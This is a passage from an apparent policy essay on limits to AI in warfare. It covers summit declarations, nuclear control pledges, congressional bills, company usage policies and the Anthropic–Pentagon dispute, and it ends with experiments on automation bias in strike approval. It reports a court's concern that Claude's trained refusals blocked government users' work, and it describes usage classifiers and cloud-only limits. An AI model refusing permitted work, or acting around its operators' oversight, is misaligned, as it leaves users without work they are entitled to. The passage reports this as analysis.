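The conference in The Hague was also the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Governments have held two more, and each summit produced a text without legal force.

| Summit | Text | Who joined |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action on safeguards and human oversight | 60 states, including the United States and China; the hosts did not invite Russia |
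| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action, which includes human control over the use of nuclear weapons | About 60 states, including the United States; China did not sign |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons | 35 of the 85 states present; the United States and China did not sign |

Fortune (2024) reported that nearly 100 countries took part in the Seoul summit, so many did not endorse that text either. The Spanish summit's text still drew less support. It encouraged clear chains of command and asked states to share information about their national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security". According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete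 policies. Several delegates also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, so the content of the text was probably not the only reason for the weaker support.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries did. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine were among the countries that signed the pledge anyway, according to Pande (2026), in *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*. Ukraine is fighting a war in which it depends heavily on drones, so its signature suggests that the principles restrict little of what an army at war wants to do.

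An analyst quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* thought the United States wanted to avoid transparency and keep its freedom of action. In his view, China objected to vague terms such as "responsible use" and feared that the rules would preserve the lead of countries that developed the technology early. These are his interpretations, not statements by either government.

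The American record shows how intentions change. The United States wrote the Declaration in 2023 and endorsed the Seoul text in 2024, but under a new president it declined to sign in 2026. Although this did not break the Declaration, a rival that had taken the earlier texts as evidence of lasting American restraint would have had to reconsider.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

The nuclear powers have been more willing to make promises about nuclear weapons than about drones. In a joint paper to the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of, and involved in, every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to maintain human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

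The 2022 promise is broader than the Biden–Xi statement because it covers the information that reaches a leader as well as the decision. Suppose software wrongly reports a missile attack and the president has six minutes to respond. If he orders a launch, a human has made the decision, as the Biden–Xi statement requires, but the software has largely determined what he decided.

The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* points out that the two leaders did not define how their commitment should work in practice. It argues that decision-makers should at least know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to question its assumptions, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

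These promises are relatively easy to keep. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that armed forces are not spending their AI budgets on nuclear decisions, and that authoritarian leaders are especially reluctant to give up control over them. In China, only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order a launch. No leader gains much by letting software decide, so the situation is close to the game of reassurance, in which a believed promise can be enough.

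The same fact limits what the promises show about other weapons. A government that will not let a machine launch a nuclear missile may still be willing to let one choose which trucks to destroy. China agreed to the statement with Biden two months after declining to sign the Seoul text, which contained a similar nuclear clause among many other provisions.

The nuclear promises are still useful because they give officials a reason to reject proposals for more automation, and other governments can ask how each state carries them out. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends that states limit themselves in this area, but recognizes that an international agreement would be hard to verify.

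### Bills in Congress

A statute binds a government more firmly than a declaration or a Pentagon directive. Repealing an American law normally takes a vote in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, so a limit set by law can outlast the officials who supported it.

The first attempts concerned nuclear weapons. In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have banned federal spending on using an autonomous weapon to launch a nuclear weapon without "meaningful human control". The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In the defence authorization act for 2025, lawmakers instead adopted a statement of policy, with no penalty for ignoring it, that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must take positive action to carry out the president's nuclear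 decisions.

The debate then moved to conventional weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues for a "statutory floor" on human involvement in lethal force. The advocacy group points out that fully autonomous weapons are not new. It is more worried that the Pentagon is adding modern AI to a much wider range of operations than older autonomous systems covered, and doing so faster than Congress is responding.

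In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization and from using AI to launch nuclear weapons. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill is more modest and would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. Both proposals will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless lawmakers pass them first.

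The value of a law like Slotkin's would depend on what counts as authorization. If switching a weapon on were enough, the law would rule out very little. It would have to specify what the person giving authorization must know and which strikes the authorization covers.

### Whether voters would punish a breach

Fearon's audience costs depend on an audience that cares. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, provide some of the best evidence on what the public thinks. In January 2026 they surveyed 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses ranged from studying satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention.

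The fully autonomous system received the lowest rating in every country, so a pledge against such systems would cover the use people like least. But its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. The question described a defensive system, and people might well be more critical of a drone that hunts soldiers or searches a town.

People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions gave the autonomous system lower ratings, but general views about the benefits of AI predicted the ratings about four times as strongly. People who saw AI as riskier were also somewhat more supportive of military AI. One explanation Jungherr and his colleagues consider is that these people expect rivals to use a dangerous technology and want their own country to have it too. If that is right, many voters would forgive a government that broke its pledge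 after an enemy had started delegating lethal decisions.

The survey did not cover broken promises, but in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), Jack Levy and colleagues tested how Americans reacted to hypothetical presidents who broke them. Respondents disapproved of a president who sent troops after promising to stay out of a conflict, but they were harsher on one who promised to send troops and then did not. A pledge to limit autonomous weapons is more like the promise to stay out, because breaking it means doing more than the government said it would. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, which concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible, but they doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking promises to adversaries when the country seemed to benefit.

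Voters would therefore probably punish a breach only mildly, and only if they learned of it. Governments that want a stronger penalty need other audiences for their commitments. An ally could refuse to allow the weapons on its territory, a legislature could withhold money, and a supplier with its own public limits could end a contract.

### The charge of cheap talk

If a government promised never to use autonomous weapons against people, one well-documented strike could show that it had broken its promise. A promise to follow "responsible practices" carries no such risk, and the texts that states have endorsed so far rely on similar terms, chiefly "appropriate" and "responsible". Critics who call pledges "cheap talk", meaning that they prove little because governments risk nothing by making them, are therefore largely right about these texts but less so about pledges in general.

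Governments also behave as if signing even a weak text has consequences. The United States and China refused to sign the 20 principles in Spain, and they would have had little reason to refuse if they thought signing would change nothing. They may have refused for diplomatic reasons unrelated to weapons, but some governments did hesitate over the content.

### Rivals without scruples

A more serious worry is that pledges restrain only governments that keep them. President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

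The United States lost little by keeping its promise, because its military thought biological weapons were of limited use and it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A state would likewise lose little by making an unconditional pledge against autonomous weapons that it doesn't much need, or that would endanger its own troops and nearby civilians. Drones that search a crowded city for people may well be weapons of this kind.

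For more valuable weapons, a conditional pledge makes more sense. Many states that joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological weapons reserved the right to use them if an enemy did so first. A government could similarly promise to keep a person in the loop for drone strikes on vehicles until an opponent stopped doing so. But the government might be mistaken, or lie, about what its opponent had done. A drone strike on a truck looks much the same from the ground whether or not a pilot approved it.

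### Pledges in place of law

Supporters of a treaty fear that pledges give governments an excuse to avoid binding rules, and American policy gives them some reason for this fear. Truthout's *Biden Administration Rejects Calls for Ban on "Killer Robots"* reports that in December 2021 an American official in Geneva rejected a binding instrument and asked for a "non-binding code of conduct" instead.

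The November 2026 conference followed a similar pattern. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the last night. An offer to negotiate a protocol became an offer to negotiate "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 3:30 in the morning, "negotiate" became "elaborate" because Russia would not accept the stronger word. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the final wording supports his account.

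Pledges did not necessarily cause this result. The United States opposed a treaty more than a year before it published its draft declaration, and Russia never joined the Declaration. Endorsing states agreed that their work would not prejudice discussions elsewhere. Austria took a leading role in the Declaration's working groups while remaining one of the strongest supporters of a treaty. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at CSET, thought the Declaration could offer a practical path towards binding rules, according to CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*.

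The history of biological weapons partly supports Kahn's view, since states opened a treaty for signature less than three years after Nixon's announcement. But Nixon's government wanted that treaty, whereas the US government now opposes one on autonomous weapons. A government that makes a pledge could show that it supports a treaty, as Nixon's did, by promising to accept the same limit in one if its main rivals do. That promise would add little burden if the government already intended to keep its pledge, and it would make the pledge much harder to use as an excuse for delaying a treaty.

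## Limits set by AI companies and robot makers

Armed forces buy much of their software from private companies, so a company can limit what machines decide by restricting what it sells or how customers may use it.

The simplest tool is a usage policy, a set of rules that a company publishes for its customers. The company can close the account of a customer who breaks the rules, but only if it can see what the customer is doing. It can also rewrite the policy whenever it likes. A contract clause is harder to change because both sides have to agree. If an army broke such a clause, the supplier could end the contract or sue, although a court would be more likely to award money than to stop a military operation.

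Technical restrictions depend less on the customer's honesty. An AI company can train a model to refuse certain requests, add software that blocks them, or keep the model off devices where it could do harm. The company builds in these restrictions before delivery and can adjust them afterwards only if it still runs the model or supplies a new one. Their main weakness is that a request often doesn't show how the answer will be used. A request to find the trucks in a photograph looks the same whether the answer goes to an analyst or a drone.

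A company can also decide on its own not to sell to an army, but a reseller may pass on its products anyway, or a rival may make the sale instead. In the United States, the government might try to force a sale under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

### Pledges and reversals, 2018 to 2025

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 160 organizations and 2,400 individuals signed, including Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. The pledge had no means of enforcement, and nobody was responsible for checking whether signatories kept to it. According to Transformer, Musk's company SpaceX reportedly competed in 2026 for a $100 million Pentagon prize for voice-controlled, autonomous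 drone swarms. Competing may not have broken the pledge, because such swarms do not necessarily select their own targets.

A month before that pledge, Google published principles that ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. It also said it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of its employees protested. The programme continued without Google, and Palantir became its leading software supplier. In February 2025 Google removed from its principles the list of uses it would not pursue. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values.

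OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company replaced this with a narrower ban on using its products to develop or use weapons. By the end of that year it was working with the defence company Anduril on systems to defend against drones.

Robot makers made a more limited promise. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other companies pledged in an open letter not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses when possible. The letter appears to have outlasted Google's and OpenAI's rules, but it required little change from the signatories, since they mostly sold robots for civilian work and said they did not object to existing military technology. They also had little control over a robot once they had sold it. In 2024 Chinese soldiers exercising in Cambodia displayed a robot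 dog carrying a rifle. It closely resembled a model made by Unitree, one of the signatories. Unitree said it did not sell to the Chinese military. Ghost Robotics, which had not signed the letter, was already supplying robot dogs to the American armed forces.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came under much heavier pressure. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

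American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon has used a version called Claude Gov since March 2025. The usage policy for that version allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. At first the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

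That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December to early March, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

Anthropic did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough to power them. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve the systems' reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. By contrast, he called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values.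 Transformer reported that Anthropic had also entered the drone-swarm competition.

The company also appealed to its values, telling the court that it was founded partly to insist on such limits. But an objection based on reliability no longer applies once the models are reliable enough, and Amodei did not name a test for deciding when they are.

He also defined fully autonomous weapons narrowly, as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate selecting and engaging targets. Anthropic therefore might not count a drone that chooses which tanks to attack while a soldier supervises it with a stop button, although the Pentagon's directive classifies such a drone as an autonomous weapon.

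On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. According to an account that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to label Claude a danger to national security while also treating it as essential.

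Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of the deadline President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next day, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the latest contract wording that "I think we are very close here."

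Michael gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo, where he wrote that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operations beyond these usage rules. Michael's worry was still reasonable, since a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to respond.

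Another complaint in the memo was that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the court news coverage identifying the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had raised the question with another software supplier, and the record does not show what troubled the executive. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to this use of Claude.

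### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

The law at issue in San Francisco concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public, and had denied it a fair chance to respond before they acted. She also found that Hegseth had no legal power to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on work unrelated to the military. The Pentagon could still buy AI from other companies.

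A supplier may have little control over a model after delivery. Lin found that once Anthropic has delivered a model, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asks it. Claude Gov has a monitoring system that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the system cannot block anything. The ban on autonomous warfare was therefore "a purely contractual limit".

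The law at issue in Washington is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to disrupt or manipulate how it works. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in the D.C. Circuit case *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that this had more than once stopped government users from getting work done. The majority counted such training as manipulation, even though it had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions.

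The two courts applied different laws and also assessed the danger differently. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority in Washington feared Anthropic might enforce its contract through training, so that a critical defence system would "fail to engage". By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates.

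Lin's findings weaken this reasoning. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model before using it, and the refusals that the government described to her came from an ordinary commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But no test can cover every request a model might receive in a war. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic gave much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

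The case was still open in late November. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

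For now, other federal agencies can use Claude, but the Pentagon can bar it from its own systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. The Pentagon did not soften its position after the August ruling. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk and cited the September decision. He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. RedState, although sympathetic to the Pentagon, reports that Anthropic had allowed weapons development. Michael may have meant the longer list of restrictions that Anthropic gave up during the negotiations.

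### OpenAI's contract

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. It listed a similar-sounding red line, "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems," but the contract terms it published are weaker.

They begin by letting the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, which is the permission that Anthropic refused to give.

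Under the weapons clause, the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Neither the law nor the Pentagon's directive clearly requires a person to approve each strike, so the clause would probably not stop OpenAI's software from directing a drone that searched for its own targets.

Another clause covers "high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker", again only where existing rules require that approval. The clause adds no new rules, but it gives OpenAI a contractual right to insist that the Pentagon follow its own.

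The terms also require testing under the January 2023 version of the directive. OpenAI has said that the contract refers to the rules as they stood at the time, so that later changes would not loosen it.

OpenAI also relies on technical restrictions. It provides its models only through the cloud, so they run in data centres and not on "edge devices" such as drones. It reasons that a weapon fighting on its own needs its AI on board, because an enemy can cut the link to a data centre. OpenAI also runs classifiers, software that checks how customers are using a model. According to Transformer, a source quoted by The Verge objected that classifiers could not confirm whether a person had reviewed a strike, and that OpenAI could not use them to block anything the government considered lawful.

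### What "cloud-only" leaves out

Keeping a model off the weapon rules out some designs. A large language model in a distant data centre would be a poor choice for a gun that has seconds to hit a missile, and a drone that depended on one would not work under heavy jamming.

But a drone that circles for an hour can wait a few seconds for an answer from the cloud. Transformer describes drones of the kind used in Ukraine, in which a cheap on-board computer recognizes objects while other tasks run in the cloud. A large model could choose the search area and write the target profile before launch. If the link then failed, a small classifier on the drone could still pick out a vehicle for the drone to strike. The combination would be an autonomous weapon even though OpenAI's model ran only in the data centre.

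Cloud-only deployment does not limit decision-support systems, because they normally run on servers. The table compares how the two companies' terms would probably apply, but neither has published its full contract.

| Use of the company's model | OpenAI's terms | Anthropic's terms |
|---|---|---|
| It runs on a drone that selects and strikes tanks with nobody supervising | Excluded, because the model would be on an edge device | Excluded |
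| It runs in the cloud and sends drones to strike targets it has selected, without approval | Allowed unless the law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Excluded |
| It writes a target profile, and a small classifier on the drone selects and strikes | Probably allowed | Unclear, because the model helps to plan the attack but does not select the target |
| It ranks 200 possible targets for an officer who approves each strike | Allowed | Apparently allowed |

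Anthropic's limit is stricter in the second row, where the difference matters most. The two companies are similar in the last row. Amodei listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the uses he was proud of, and neither company's published terms specify how long an officer must spend on a recommended target or what the officer must know about it. Most of the work that machines now do for armies in finding, identifying and ranking targets therefore falls outside both companies' limits.

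One advantage of OpenAI's arrangement is that the company runs classifiers on its own model and so has at least some chance of noticing misuse, whereas Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov. A weak limit may sometimes restrain a customer more than a strict one if the supplier can check compliance only with the weak one.

### Who should decide

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. American voters can replace a president, and their representatives can change the law, but they cannot remove a company's executives. Commanders also need to know their tools will work during a battle. If ten suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, an officer might have to check ten contracts before combining their products in one operation.

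Anthropic accepted much of this. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that private companies should have no role in operational decisions, and that Anthropic's two exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas". He also offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost while the Pentagon moved to another provider. On this view, a company that states its limits before signing does not veto anything, because the customer can choose another supplier.

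Defenders of Anthropic can add that a maker often understands its product's faults better than the buyer does. An aircraft manufacturer sets a maximum load for its planes, and nobody sees this as an attempt to command the air force. However, an air force can test the plane itself and exceed the limit in an emergency, and the Pentagon could similarly argue that its own realistic tests should count for more than a supplier's opinion. A clear warning would be enough if only the buyer were at risk, but a weapon's mistakes also kill civilians, who never agreed to take the risk. A company that expects its product to kill the wrong people therefore has good reason to withhold it.

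The law does not settle how much a person must know about a strike, so a contract for "any lawful use" largely leaves that question to the Pentagon. A company's policy is not a good substitute for a law, because executives can drop it as easily as the Pentagon can rewrite its directive. Congress is better placed to set the limit, and if it did, suppliers would have less reason to write their own.

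Judge Lin sensibly concluded that the government may decide how to fight and whom to buy from, but may not punish a company for publicly criticizing its plans. The September decision makes it much riskier for a company to refuse the government's demands. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk. The majority's reasoning might also apply to OpenAI, which likewise trains its models to refuse some requests and monitors how customers use them.

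The government would have a better case for compelling a company if that company alone controlled something the country could not fight without, because its refusal would then work much like a veto. Hegseth's remark about his many other vendors suggests that Anthropic was not in that position.

### What the refusal cost and what it changed

Anthropic lost its military contracts. It told the court in San Francisco that the full set of measures could cost it 50 to 100% of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

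The company had enough money to withstand this treatment. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the most any company has raised in a listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A small drone-software company that sells mainly to the Pentagon probably could not have survived the same treatment. Other suppliers may therefore decide to keep their limits private or set none.

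Anthropic's commitment is more believable because the company had a contract to lose, much as visible spending makes a state's pledge more believable. The 2018 pledge is weaker evidence because many of the organizations that signed it had no such contract.

There is much less evidence that the refusal reduced the delegation of lethal decisions. OpenAI filled part of the gap the same day, on terms the Pentagon could accept. Replacing Claude took longer. The Pentagon still used it to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to the CNBC report quoted by Freedom Bunker. By November Michael said the Pentagon no longer used it for "war activities". Anthropic has therefore kept Claude out of autonomous weapons, as far as anyone outside the Pentagon can tell, but it has not stopped the Pentagon from using another company's AI to build them.

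One company's refusal has little force if the Pentagon can turn to another supplier. Suppose five companies could supply a suitable model, and each has an 80% chance of holding to the same limit under pressure. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the Pentagon would find a willing supplier about two times in three. In practice, each company is more likely to give way if it expects a rival to take the contract, so their decisions are not independent. An army can also do without a willing supplier by running a model that its developer has released for anyone to download.

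Company limits would have more effect if the leading suppliers adopted the same ones and expected each other to keep them. Some of their employees might support this, since a group from OpenAI and Google filed a brief in Anthropic's favour. But an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer could break antitrust law, and the Pentagon could still treat each company as a supply-chain risk.

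## Whether a person who approves a strike controls it

Governments, campaigners and AI companies disagree about how much of an attack a machine may decide, but all rely on human judgment at some point. For decision-support systems, they usually rely on an officer who approves each strike. That officer makes attacks safer only by noticing and rejecting bad targets.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

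Automation bias can lead an officer to approve a strike on a lorry because software has labelled it a tank (an error of commission), or to assume a target is fine because the software raised no alarm (an error of omission). People can also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) found that time pressure makes people rely more on an automated system. Its 129 participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds, and participants gave their own answer before seeing the system's.

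A heavy workload has a similar effect. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* gives the example of a fighter pilot supervising drones in combat who receives a quick list of targets and could easily miss that one is a wrongly tagged civilian aircraft. Fatigue may also make people too sure of themselves. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes an experiment on detecting undersea threats in which tired participants became more confident in their false alarms.

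A poor display can make careful review impossible. War on the Rocks (2026) points out that an officer who sees five possible targets can at least question the one the software recommends, but cannot correct the software's choice if the display leaves out the alternatives.

More accurate software can also make people check less. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This is partly reasonable. Suppose a reviewer working alone is right 72% of the time, the software is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The software is right and the reviewer wrong in 0.9 × 0.28, or 25.2%, of cases. The reverse happens in 0.1 × 0.72, or 7.2%. When they disagree, the software is therefore right about 78% of the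 time:

25.2 ÷ (25.2 + 7.2) ≈ 0.78.

A reviewer who knew only these figures would be right most often by always deferring to the software, but would then catch none of its errors. The reviewer can improve on the software's decisions only with evidence about the particular target that the software lacks or has misread.

### People who followed random advice

The most alarming results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The robot said it could make mistakes, but nobody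 told them its advice was random.

In the first experiment, the 135 participants reversed their identification in 58% of the cases in which the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from about 72% to 54%. In the second, the 423 online participants did so in 67% of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Whether the robot looked human made little difference.

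These people had some reason to defer. On average, they were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and they never learned whether they had been right. In the second experiment, they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. The results therefore show how unsure people respond to a machine's advice when they have only a fading memory to check it against. Holbrook and his colleagues did not recruit soldiers, and they acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military targeting.

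In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a more ordinary task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from a human analyst or an algorithm and could change their answer, which they did 23% of the time.

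Experience with AI made a modest difference. When the advice came from an algorithm, the chance that people switched their answer was about 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think the middle group knows enough to trust AI but not enough to see its limits. People also switched more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and their general trust in AI was related to how often they switched. Some of the advice was correct, so switching was often right, and these rates don't show how much harm relying on AI caused.

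### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide, cadets followed an algorithm's wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, against 9.0% for the comparison group. These figures are low partly because the totals include trials in which the advice was right. When they counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for other differences, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

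Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, so whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not help them accept good advice. Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but they were not randomly assigned to West Point. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission.

The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, particularly if many civilians were likely to be harmed. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect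 of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The result is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a person's. It is weaker evidence of how many wrong targets they would approve, because a reviewer can distrust software in general and still miss the one bad target in ten. According to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation, but they also made people more willing to approve the software's targets, which is an improvement only if those targets are good.

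Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers in Australia short films of a person approaching friendly troops (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). The trainees controlled a simulated gun and had orders to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some films carried labels like those a vision system would produce, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' choices.

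In one set of films, trainees were much less likely to make the right choice when the person held a camera than when he held a rifle, and correct labels did not help them. They may have ignored the labels altogether because the experimenters had warned them that labels could be wrong.

People can also defer too readily to human advisers. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced an imaginary dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. When the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, 30 cadets moved towards that option, and the share was almost the same in both groups. Of those 30, 28 changed their answer again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians. Every cadet received advice, so some might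 have changed their minds without it. But the result suggests that replacing software with a persuasive analyst would not guarantee independent judgment.

### What the laboratory leaves out

Experiments can show whether a single change, such as giving people less time or changing the source of the advice, makes them rely on it more. But they cannot be used to estimate how often an officer in a war will approve a bad target, because participants in a 12-minute survey are not in the tenth hour of a shift or being asked by a commander for more targets.

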